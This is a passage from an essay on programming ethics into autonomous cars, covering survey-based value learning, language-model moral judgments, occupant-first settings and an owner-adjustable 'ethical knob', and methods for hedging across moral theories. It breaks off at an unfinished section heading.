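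The study also had only two raters, both from a college population, and neither had studied ethical theory. If only a third of the public shared their preference, two people picked at random would still both have it one time in nine. Mbrice and colleagues accept that the finding applies only to this pair. It still illustrates the risk that a reward model trained on a few people's comparisons could pass their quirks on to every car in a company's fleet.

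### Asking a language model instead

Language models have read a great deal of human moral argument, so a designer might hope to skip the survey and ask one. The idea is less remote than it sounds, given that Waymo already uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of them answered 10,000 dilemmas each. Takemoto then computed the same nine effects as in the human data and measured each model's distance D from the human average. For a model of size S,

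$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Making a model ten times larger cuts its distance from the human average by about 21 per cent, so halving that distance takes a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounts for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to the human average, especially the small ones. A later release date made no difference once Takemoto had allowed for size and model family.

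However, closeness to the human average is a strange measure of moral judgment, because that average includes some preference for high-status people over low-status ones. A model that ignored status would score as less aligned than one that reproduced the bias.

Designers can also choose the values themselves. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew ten principles, including benevolence and propriety, from 131 Confucian classics and attached them to 135 worked driving cases. Their language-model driver looks up the three most similar cases before each decision. On a simulated highway, it completed 30 decisions without a crash in 93 per cent of runs in the easiest traffic and 72 per cent in the hardest, beating the best rival by 8 and 25 percentage points. These tests contained no dilemmas, so they show that the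 cases helped the model drive safely, but not whether the public would share the principles.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving, so the drivers' judgment shapes the system even though most of them have never answered a question about ethics. The network predicts what the driver did in each scene, and training corrects it when it is wrong. If the recorded drivers leave less room when they overtake cyclists than when they overtake cars, the network will learn to do the same, along with any judgment this implies about how much a cyclist's safety matters.

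Choosing which recordings to train on is therefore a moral choice. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) proposes training on the paths of vehicles near the recording car as well as on the expert driver's own. This provides more training data from each recording, but the system also learns the habits of drivers whom nobody selected for their skill or care. The paper warns that a system trained by imitation can learn shortcuts that lead to undesired behaviour, and that driving learned in one place may not suit another.

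Systems that learn by trial and error also acquire such weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares a standard agent, whose reward ignores how risk falls on different road users, with "selfish" and "ethical" versions. The standard agent still imposed risks on everyone around it. The selfish version, whose reward accounts for its own risk, put others in less danger too, and the ethical version reduced that danger further overall, with little or no extra risk to itself. With one learning method, though, the ethical version sometimes left other people slightly worse off than the selfish one did, so even a weight that designers set deliberately may not have the effect they expect.

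An outsider can sometimes work the weights out from behaviour. Suppose a car sees something in the road that is either a pedestrian or a plastic bag, and let p be the probability that it is a pedestrian. Braking makes sense when p times the cost of hitting a pedestrian exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of stopping for nothing. A car that starts to brake at a probability p* therefore treats the two costs as being in the ratio

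$$\frac{L_{\text{hit}}}{L_{\text{stop}}} = \frac{1 - p^{*}}{p^{*}}$$

If a vehicle brakes once the chance of hitting a pedestrian reaches 1 per cent, its braking rule weights a collision 99 times as heavily as a needless stop, compared with 19 times if it waits until 5 per cent. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) shows how to estimate this ratio from a system's error rates, without access to its code, and recovers it for 20 simulated agents whose true ratios were known.

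The same reasoning works for speed. Suppose driving 1 km/h faster would raise the chance of an accident by 0.00001 and lower the chance of arriving late by 0.001. If the car keeps its present speed, that choice implies that an accident is 100 times as bad as being late. Bontempi imagines a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and now drives in central Naples. If it keeps its old speeds, and an extra 1 km/h adds ten times as much accident risk on the crowded streets, the implied ratio drops from 100 to 10. A buyer who accepts the car's driving style also accepts that lower ratio, even though nobody decided that lives in Naples were worth less.

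This method assumes that the car's behaviour is optimal for some set of weights. A network that often fails to detect cyclists at dusk would appear to give them less weight, even if the fault was in its perception. Bontempi's tests are also toy simulations, far simpler than a commercial driving network. Still, a regulator could ask for this calculation from a company that says its system has no moral settings.

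### What a majority may not decide

The best-known objection to learning from the public is that cars should not act on some of the public's preferences. Nagler and Helbing argue that letting a crowd rank children above the elderly, or athletes above overweight people, would overturn the principle of equality that underlies human rights and many constitutions. Germany's ethics commission took the same position.

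Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and they never proposed letting a majority decide. They add that a government which refuses to favour children should know it will have to explain why. Designers can also protect rights in the voting system by deleting age, gender, fitness and status from the list of features before learning begins. The remaining features are mostly the number of people, their role on the road and whether they obeyed the law.

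This addresses the complaint about ageist and sexist cars, but a majority can still shift danger onto a minority using permitted features. If most voters drive and few ride motorcycles, averaged preferences might give too little weight to a motorcyclist's risk, even if the model uses no forbidden category. Preventing this requires a limit that votes can't change, such as a cap on individual risk or a duty to people who are not involved.

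Nagler and Helbing would go further and have the car decide at random, giving everyone the same weight. In the street example, a lottery that gives the three manoeuvres equal chances produces an average total risk of 0.125, compared with 0.100 for swerving left. They fear that any departure from impartiality would weaken the incentive to make roads safe for everybody. But a car that ignores personal features and minimises total risk is already impartial in one clear sense, and it does less harm than the lottery.

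### What people say when the question changes

The Moral Machine did not let respondents answer that age or gender shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that option in a survey of about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When respondents had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7 per cent chose women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent chose that option. In another of their studies, 89.9 per cent preferred a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one whose decisions also depended on who those people were.

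In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options in the survey mentioned killing, while the option to treat people equally did not. Bigman and Gray had already tried a version in which all three options mentioned killing, and support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status, but 53.1 per cent wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law.

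The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had adjusted sliders after finishing a session to show how much each factor should matter. They could express indifference by putting a slider in the middle. The most common position on gender, fitness and social status was equality, though for social status this contradicted the choices users had made in the game. Users still strongly preferred saving more people, sparing those who crossed legally and sparing the young.

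In both the slider and survey results, people wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. On age, around 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's survey respondents wanted equal treatment, while slider users favoured the young. The sliders may exaggerate this preference, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Survey respondents may also have overstated their support for equality because it is the more socially acceptable answer.

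The status result gives some support to learning from people, because it shows that they will correct their own snap judgments when they see them summarised. Designers could show respondents the rule their answers imply and ask whether they would want cars to follow it. The same check would be useful for imitation learning, since drivers who routinely pass cyclists too closely might well object to a car that had learned to do it from them.

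## Putting the occupant first, or letting the owner choose

The Moral Machine experiment asked people how cars in general should behave. Someone buying a car also has a personal interest in how it will treat the people inside. One view is that a car should give its occupant special protection. A related view is that owners should decide how the car weighs their safety against everyone else's.

In the street example, a car that puts its occupant first brakes in a straight line because the occupant's risk is then lowest, at 0.006, against 0.010 for swerving left and 0.120 for hitting the barrier. Compared with swerving left, braking lowers the occupant's risk by 0.004 but raises the combined risk to the other two people by 0.060. A duty-based planner would also brake, but to keep the motorcyclist out of the conflict.

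### What a car might owe the person inside

People who take charge of someone's safety usually owe that person more than they owe a stranger. Few people would call a doctor biased for putting her own patients ahead of other doctors' patients. A carmaker has taken its customer's money and promised safe transport, and the customer has given up control of the car and with it the chance to act in self-defence. One participant in *All things equal*, a study of how autonomous-vehicle experts reason about trolley problems, also favoured putting the occupant first. The participant felt that human drivers are egoistic by nature, so cars should act as they would.

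The doctor comparison also shows the limit of this duty. A doctor may treat her own patient first, but she may not take a stranger's kidney to do it. A special duty is a good reason to help one person before another, but a much weaker reason to endanger someone else, such as a pedestrian who has neither bought anything from the carmaker nor agreed to the risk.

Carmakers also have a commercial motive for putting occupants first. *All things equal* reports that Mercedes-Benz announced it would put occupants ahead of other road users, and presumes it did so because a car that might sacrifice its buyer is hard to sell. Daimler, then the parent company, reportedly disowned the statement. Wanting to sell cars is not a moral argument by itself, but it becomes one if the cars are much safer than human drivers, because lost sales would then mean more deaths.

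### The ethical knob

The argument from autonomy starts from the idea that a machine making moral choices acts as a proxy for somebody. The philosopher Jason Millar holds that this should be the user, and that designers should build in options where they reasonably can. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes one such option, an imaginary dial with an altruistic setting that favours third parties, an egoistic one that favours passengers, and an impartial one in between. The passenger could turn it before any trip, for instance when a child is on board.

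Contissa and colleagues base part of their case on law. Many legal systems excuse a driver who harms someone else to escape a deadly danger that the driver did not cause. The excuse may not cover a programmer who makes the same choice, because the programmer is in no danger. The knob returns the choice to the passenger, whose life is at stake. When the passenger's life is not at stake, the knob has no effect, and Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths.

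Because real crashes are uncertain, they also describe a continuous version. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

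The same weights can be applied to the risks in the street example:

$$\text{brake: } 0.150 - 0.144\,x \qquad \text{left: } 0.090 - 0.080\,x \qquad \text{right: } 0.120\,x$$

Below x = 0.45 the car hits the barrier, and between 0.45 and about 0.94 it swerves left. It brakes only above that, where the owner values their own safety more than fifteen times as much as a stranger's. An owner who sets the knob to "twice as important as other people" gets the same manoeuvre as an impartial owner. Strict occupant priority is therefore a far more extreme position than ordinary self-preference, and the argument from a carmaker's duty supports only the milder position.

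Contissa and colleagues also worry about the most selfish settings. At x = 0.95, a car would choose to run over a pedestrian with certainty rather than accept a 10 per cent chance of killing its passenger. They doubt that this would be lawful, and think each legal system should set a limit on selfishness, with manufacturers liable if the knob goes past it. They also expect selfish settings to raise insurance premiums.

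Accepting a limit of this kind means conceding a lot to critics of the knob. The appeal to autonomy is most persuasive when people choose risks for themselves. Owners do that when they pick the altruistic setting, at least if they are travelling alone, but those who pick the egoistic setting are mostly choosing risks for other people.

### What buyers told the surveys

The best-known evidence comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), whose paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* appeared in *Science* the following year. They surveyed a total of 1,928 Americans in six online surveys between June and November 2015.

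| Survey | Participants | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approval when it saved only one, rising with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Would you buy the car, imagining a family member beside you? | Median likelihood 19 out of 100 if it minimised deaths, 50 if it protected passengers |
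| 4 | 267 | Share out 100 points among several algorithms | A car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | Median likelihood 21, against 59 without the law |

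Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths and were happy for others to own them, but preferred not to ride in them themselves. They conclude that regulation might be needed to get these cars onto the road, but that by putting buyers off, it might also lead to more deaths than it prevents.

Invented figures show how strong that second point could be. Suppose a region would have 100 road deaths a year with human drivers only, 10 if every car were driverless and put its occupants first, and 9 if every car were driverless and minimised total harm. Suppose also that deaths fall in proportion to the share of cars that are driverless. If half of all drivers buy occupant-first cars, 55 people die each year. A law requiring the harm-minimising setting would reduce deaths further only if at least 49.5 per cent of drivers still bought driverless cars, a drop of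 no more than half a percentage point.

The argument will no longer apply once nearly everyone rides in driverless cars, because there will be few sales left to lose. It also depends on people acting as they told the surveys they would, and the questions were unusually grim. In the third survey's scenario, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reproduces to test language models, a car on a bridge must either run over 20 pedestrians or plunge into the river with the respondent and a family member inside. Even the car that would save its passengers had a median purchase likelihood of only 50. Patrick Lin, in *Autonomes Fahren*, suggests that users may be more forgiving if companies explain in advance that self-sacrifice can be a deliberate feature.

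### Later surveys

Later work has reproduced the gap only in part. For *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Of the British respondents, 55.3 per cent thought all cars should save the most lives, and 45.7 per cent would choose that setting for their own. In Japan, 54.6 per cent wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and slightly more, 56.9 per cent, wanted this of the car they would buy. When the cars were given prices, the average respondent would have needed a discount of about £3,170 in Britain and £6,470 in Japan to choose an occupant-first car over one that saves the most lives.

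The answers changed a good deal when respondents imagined a young relative. If the relative often rode in the car, 57 per cent of the British respondents chose to save occupants. If the relative was often a pedestrian, 50 per cent chose to save pedestrians.

The most useful result for the adoption argument concerns mandatory settings. At the start, 74 per cent of the British respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car, but only 47 per cent said so if every car had to save its occupants. Average willingness to buy was almost the same under this rule, which favours buyers, as under an impartial rule requiring every car to save the most lives.

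Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting owners choose would sell the most cars. About 77 per cent of the British respondents would buy a car under at least one of the three settings, which supports that conclusion. But respondents answered the opening question before reading about the settings, so some of the later drop may have come from learning that a car might have to choose who dies. And people who would buy a pedestrian-saving car if everyone else had one too may not buy one if their neighbours can pick the selfish setting.

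Two studies since 2024 test the dilemma under more realistic conditions. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), a representative sample of 1,807 Germans chose where to position a driverless car in the gap between two other vehicles. The chance of a collision was very small, but any collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle of the gap was safest for the car. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined themselves inside and the move slightly raised their own risk. They did much the same when the car was empty. In a follow-up, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for them, so few can have misunderstood the added risk.

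This suggests that people are less selfish about small risks than about certain death. It doesn't quite test the dilemma of 2015, though, because Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive. The earlier respondents also gave generous answers about what a car should do, but became selfish when asked what they would buy.

*Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a Korean experiment on buying, in which 1,032 people chose between cars that differed in price, accident rate, liability, personalisation and whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian. On average, whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. That average can hide opposing preferences, and men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes did lean towards protecting the driver. A lower accident rate made the cars much more attractive, as did making manufacturers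 or software developers liable. These results raise doubts about the ethical knob, which Contissa and colleagues hoped would increase acceptance while moving responsibility onto the user, since the participants preferred the companies to be liable.

### The case for one setting for everybody

The street example quantifies the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller cite as an objection to personal settings. An owner's setting affects their own risk only when they are in the car. When they are the pedestrian or the motorcyclist, their risk depends on other people's settings. If an owner is equally likely to be in any of the three roles, their average risk per scene is as follows.

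| | Other cars put occupants first | Other cars minimise total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Own car puts its occupant first | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| Own car minimises total harm | 0.053 | 0.033 |

Whatever other owners do, the selfish setting lowers this owner's risk by about 0.001. But if everyone chooses it, each owner's risk is 0.052 when it could have been 0.033, an increase fourteen times as large as the reduction each sought. As Bracanović recounts the argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, even owners who began with unselfish settings would eventually notice that others were taking advantage of them, and switch. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose the harm-minimising setting on every car.

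The argument weakens for people who rarely leave their cars. Someone who is the occupant in more than about 88 per cent of these scenes, and splits the rest evenly between walking and riding, does better when every car is selfish. But the example contains no second car. On real roads, other people's selfish cars also endanger drivers, so even someone who nearly always drives has something to gain from a common rule.

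A prisoner's dilemma also requires people to care only about themselves, and the later surveys found many who don't. Owners gain so little from the selfish setting here that conscience might be enough to stop them from choosing it. Where it isn't, insurance could discourage them. If a premium charged the owner for the full 0.060 of extra risk to others, the selfish setting would be worth the money only to owners who valued their own safety at more than fifteen times the rate of compensation. The drawback is that rich owners could buy priority over everyone else on the street.

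Bracanović rejects selfish settings because they treat other people merely as means to the owner's survival, and cites a poll in which 64 per cent said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. Bracanović also rejects mandatory settings because they take a life-or-death decision away from the individual and still sacrifice some people for others. The proposed alternative is a car with no rule for choosing one life over another. It is hard to see how to build one, because a planner without such a rule still distributes risk every time it picks a gap or a speed.

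Another compromise is for the car to choose at random between saving its users and sacrificing them. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) examines this approach, which might reassure buyers who fear a car that is certain to sacrifice them. In the street example, tossing a coin between braking and swerving left would be a poor trade-off, because it would lower the occupant's risk by 0.002 but add 0.028 to the total.

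The more promising compromise is a common rule that could still give owners a knob with a limited range. If the law let owners give themselves up to twice the weight of others, no owner's car would brake in the street example, and all cars except those of the more altruistic owners would swerve left. This would remove the worst of the dilemma while leaving owners a real choice in closer cases.

### When the passenger does not own the car

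All of this assumes a private buyer, but many driverless cars are taxis. A taxi passenger has not chosen the car's software and may never learn how it was set. The operator chooses for thousands of cars at once. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. One driver can treat the danger of a single turn as negligible, but across a large fleet these risks add up to a significant number of expected injuries.

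An operator that had to compensate everyone it hurt at the same rate would have a financial reason to minimise total harm, and the prisoner's dilemma between owners would largely disappear. Unequal compensation changes this. In a blog post about driverless taxis, Dirk Riehle suggests that a passenger's death could become a more manageable financial risk than a bystander's. In the street example, hitting the barrier is the cheapest manoeuvre if an injured passenger costs the operator less than about 82 per cent of what an injured stranger costs. The customer would then need protection from the operator. Competition creates the opposite incentive, since operators want their passengers back and could advertise how well they protect them.

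Riehle's remedy is to let riders keep their moral settings on their phones and send the settings to the taxi at the start of the trip. But two strangers sharing a ride might have different settings. A taxi on its way to a pickup has no occupant to put first, so in the street example it could steer into the barrier without risking anyone.

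## Hedging across moral theories

Whoever sets the common rule for every car, or the limits on an owner's knob, may still be unsure which rule is right after hearing the arguments. A design team might think that minimising total harm is probably correct, but take seriously the idea that a car must never endanger a bystander. The team could pick one rule anyway, or it could have the car act on several rules at once, with more influence for those the team finds more credible. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this kind of hedging to autonomous vehicles in 2017, and other researchers have proposed it for AI systems in general.

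The case for hedging rests on a comparison with factual uncertainty, where it makes sense to brake for what is probably a plastic bag in case it is a pedestrian. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that people should treat moral doubts the same way. People don't adopt a different theory of decision-making for doubts about biology, so it would be arbitrary to adopt one for doubts about morality. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reply that what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how confident they are in it. That may be so, but it doesn't help a team that has to ship software without knowing which view is true.

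### From credences to a manoeuvre

Suppose the team developing the car in the street example has a credence of 0.5 in minimising total harm, 0.3 in sparing bystanders and 0.2 in maximin over harm. Sparing bystanders here means not endangering the motorcyclist, so braking and hitting the barrier are equally acceptable under this rule.

The simplest method, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. The car then minimises total harm and swerves left.

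Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes every theory into account. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. If cᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of manoeuvre a under that theory, the car picks the manoeuvre with the highest

$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i\,CW_i(a)$$

The formula requires all scores to be on one scale. An easy way to do this is to score the best manoeuvre under each theory 1 and the worst 0, and to place the others proportionally between them. Total risk runs from 0.100 for the left swerve to 0.156 for braking, so the barrier, at 0.120, scores 0.64.

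| Manoeuvre | Least total harm (0.5) | Sparing bystanders (0.3) | Maximin over harm (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Swerve left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Swerve right | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

The car now hits the barrier, which is a decent option for total harm and at least joint best on the other two theories. The car would swerve left only if the credence in least total harm rose above about 0.74. This threshold is the same however the team divides the remaining credence, because the barrier scores 1 and the left swerve scores 0 on both of the other theories.

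Borda voting needs only each theory's ranking of the options. With three options, the top one under each theory gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none, with ties sharing the points. Weighting the points by credence in each theory gives the barrier 1.35, the left swerve 1.00 and braking 0.65, so the car again hits the barrier.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates for each theory debate, bargain and vote. Each theory gets seats in proportion to its credence. Here the theories would get 50, 30 and 20 seats, and a vote between going left and going right would end in a 50–50 tie. The bystanders' delegates might break the tie by offering, in exchange for votes now, their support on a later decision that matters less to them, but a programmer would have to specify which bargains the delegates can make.

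In code, expected choiceworthiness would look much like the Munich planner, which also adds up weighted principles, but the weights mean different things. The Munich planner weights each principle by how much it contributes to the right answer, while expected choiceworthiness weights each theory by its credence, the probability that the theory is correct. A good argument against a theory is therefore a reason to lower its weight.

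### Why not just follow the favourite?

A team that follows its favourite theory doesn't need to compare scores across theories, but the result depends on how it counts them. Suppose the team notices that "least total harm" covers two views, one that weights severe injuries steeply and one that weights them evenly, and gives each a credence of 0.25. Sparing bystanders, at 0.3, is now the favourite, so the car is no longer allowed to swerve left, even though the situation on the street is the same and the team is as confident as before that total harm is what matters.

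Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, would count two views as one theory only if they agreed in every possible case. MacAskill and colleagues reply that every theory would then have a tiny credence. In their example, someone has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of a theory that gives priority to the worse off. Under the method, this person should follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98 other theories. The problem is worse for cars, because every possible set of injury weights would be a separate theory.

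A variant picks the option most likely to be right, regardless of how the theories are counted. In the street example, left and right tie at 0.5 because the method ignores how much is at stake under each theory. MacAskill and colleagues object to this with the case of Susan, who must decide how to use some medicine and has no idea whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, but it seems the sensible choice even though Susan can be certain that it is not the best one.

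That is a persuasive reason to prefer some form of hedging. But hedging requires "slightly wrong" and "extremely wrong" to mean the same thing on both views, a requirement that following the favourite theory avoids.

### Putting theories on one scale

Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, counts comparing values across theories among the most serious worries about hedging. A harm-minimiser can say how much worse a harm of 0.156 is than one of 0.100, but it is much less clear how many units of harm equal endangering one motorcyclist.

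Scaling every theory's scores from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally under each theory. In the street example, the best and worst manoeuvres for total harm differ by only 0.056, yet before the credences are applied, that gap counts as much as the difference between endangering a bystander and not doing so. A gap of 0.0001 would count just as much.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried two methods that aim to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its scores come in. In Nash voting, a separate software agent represents each theory and has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The agents train against one another until, ideally, none can do better by voting differently. Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly from the scores:

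$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_i c_i\,\frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here Qᵢ(a) is the value of action a and its later consequences under theory i, μᵢ is the average of these values over the available actions, and σᵢ is their typical spread. Applied to the street example alone, this gives 0.57 for the barrier, −0.12 for the left swerve and −0.45 for braking.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on trolley problems in a simple grid world. In the classic version, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, no matter how many people were on the track, because each agent had only one decision to vote on and spent its whole budget on it. When two trolley problems came in a row, the agents saved some of their budget for the second, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

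Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In another test, the system could push one man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian theory favoured pushing and the duty-based theory favoured doing nothing, but diverting the trolley was tolerable under both. Variance voting chose to divert it when the credences in the two theories were close, while Nash voting almost never did.

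Variance voting had a different flaw. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a huge number of people, many decisions changed from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though neither theory recommended pressing the button. The button greatly widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, and dividing by that spread made the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley seem trivial.

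The 0-to-1 scale has the same weakness. Suppose the planner in the street example also considers driving on without braking, for a total risk of 0.81 and a worst harm of 0.9. No theory on the list recommends this. But on the stretched scale for total harm, the barrier now scores 0.97, barely below the left swerve, and the left swerve wins only if the credence in least total harm exceeds 0.97. If a team's credence were 0.8, its car would swerve left without the added option and right with it. Real planners generate many candidates each time, so this could happen often.

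Designers can reduce the problem by fixing the scale in advance over a large collection of driving scenes. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula already averages the spread over the situations that the system encounters. A fixed scale also keeps trivial differences in risk small. Designers still have to choose the scenes, and a set full of crashes would give a different scale from a set of ordinary commutes.

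Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the method of comparison should depend on the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that justify them. MacAskill and colleagues would choose the method according to how much information each theory provides. If the theories only rank the options, for instance, Borda voting is enough. This is a good answer to the objection that hedging requires a common scale. But Borda voting ignores how far apart the options are, so it would treat the barrier as halfway between the other two options on total harm even if it were almost as bad as braking.

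### Where the credences come from

A credence of 0.3 in sparing bystanders need not be exact, which is one reply to the objection that the number is made up. Under the scaled scores, the car steers into the barrier at any credence in least total harm below 0.74, so team members who set that credence at 0.4 and 0.6 can agree on the manoeuvre. MacAskill and colleagues likewise say that their account does not depend on exact credences.

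Researchers have also tried to estimate credences from data. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) describes a statistical model that sorts a population into a small number of classes, each with its own moral preferences. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023), Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues built a moral parliament from the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine users who completed all 13 dilemmas.

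The Delft team defined six principles: save the most lives of any species, save the most human lives, save the most years of human life, sacrifice the car's occupants before involving pedestrians, do the same and otherwise stay on course, and save pedestrians who are crossing legally. The more often people's choices fitted a principle, the more of the parliament's 100 seats it received. The team then compared Borda voting with a simple majority and with letting the largest group decide, by counting how many of the six principles each outcome respected or violated.

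Borda voting appeared to do best on average. With only two outcomes, it differs from a majority vote mainly because delegates can give zero points when their principle doesn't settle the case. But results varied widely across dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six, and Kuilman and colleagues decline to claim a meaningful advantage. They warn that a parliament built on badly chosen principles will produce bad decisions under any voting system. They left out virtue ethics because it was too hard to formalise.

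The choice of principles probably affected the results more than the paper suggests. Three of the six principles are versions of saving lives, so a single choice to save the larger group could earn seats for all three. The scoring then counts saving the larger group as respecting three principles. A list with one version of saving lives and three kinds of duty would produce a different parliament from the same answers.

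The result in the street example also depends on which theories are on the list. The car hits the barrier partly because none of the three theories gives the occupant special protection. If the team gave just over a quarter of its credence to a theory that puts the occupant first, and reduced its credence in the other three in proportion, the car would go left again under the scaled scores.

Survey data also measure how popular a theory is, not how likely it is to be right. If 30 per cent of people believe in sparing bystanders, a public authority has a reason to give that view some weight, but this doesn't mean the view has a 30 per cent chance of being true. A team that uses such figures is in effect dividing influence among citizens, which raises the problems of averaging people's preferences.

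In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that survey-based credences should also change with the situation. Suppose survey respondents said that a car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. A car actually in the tunnel, however, could slide along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Crashing into the wall might still have the better expected result, but given this alternative, it looks more like heroism than a duty. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in the theory that requires it.

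They also lower a theory's credence for options whose consequences are hard to predict. In their main example, a firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need if a military blockade continues. They start with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. For the insulin option, they multiply this credence by 0.1 because the robot's forecast about the blockade is unreliable, then rescale so that the credences sum to 1, which gives 0.13. For the patient, the credence stays at 0.6.

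A system that uses different credences for different options can choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Szabo and Modgil prove this for a class of methods. In one of their cases, two theories score the insulin at 1 and 4 and the patient at 0 and 3, so both favour the insulin. The adjusted credences produce totals of 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault.

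If a car rejected a manoeuvre that was better according to every theory in its software, the manufacturer would find that choice very hard to defend after a crash. Applying one set of credences to all the manoeuvres in a scene prevents this. Doubts about a forecast belong in the probabilities of outcomes.

### When an unlikely theory takes over

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with low credence can determine the choice if it assigns high enough stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A robot can either save one person it can see in a burning room or break into another room where there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, favours trying to save the four. A the­ory that requires rescuing the visible person has a credence of only 0.01, but it assigns −10,000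 to abandoning that person and −1,000 to saving them. The weighted totals are −100.99 for trying to save the four and −11.98 for saving the one, so the robot saves the visible person even though its designers almost entirely reject the theory that favours doing so.

Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen at any credence above zero if the stakes are high enough. It happens in the street example with less extreme numbers. Suppose a rule that a car must never leave its lane gets a credence of 0.01, the other credences shrink in proportion, and any swerve scores −100 under that rule. The barrier's score then drops from 0.82 to −0.19, and the car brakes in a straight line, which was its worst option before.

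Keeping every theory's scores between 0 and 1 prevents a theory with little credence from dominating the decision, because a theory with a credence of 0.01 can then add no more than 0.01 to any total. Believers in absolute duties will object that this misrepresents their view, which holds that some wrongs are vastly worse than others. Szabo and colleagues agree that such differences can't simply be scaled away, and suggest limiting the influence of extreme scores instead. A trimmed mean does this by dropping the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a fixed share of credence such as 0.1, while a weighted median uses only the middle score.

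They prove that no theory with a low credence can reliably dominate the median. The drawback is that any theory with a credence above 0.5 determines the choice by itself. If the credence in least total harm rose from 0.50 to 0.51, the median would send the car left, regardless of the other theories and of how much was at stake. Szabo and colleagues favour moderate trimming as a compromise, which seems sensible for cars.

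### Asking what the team would regret

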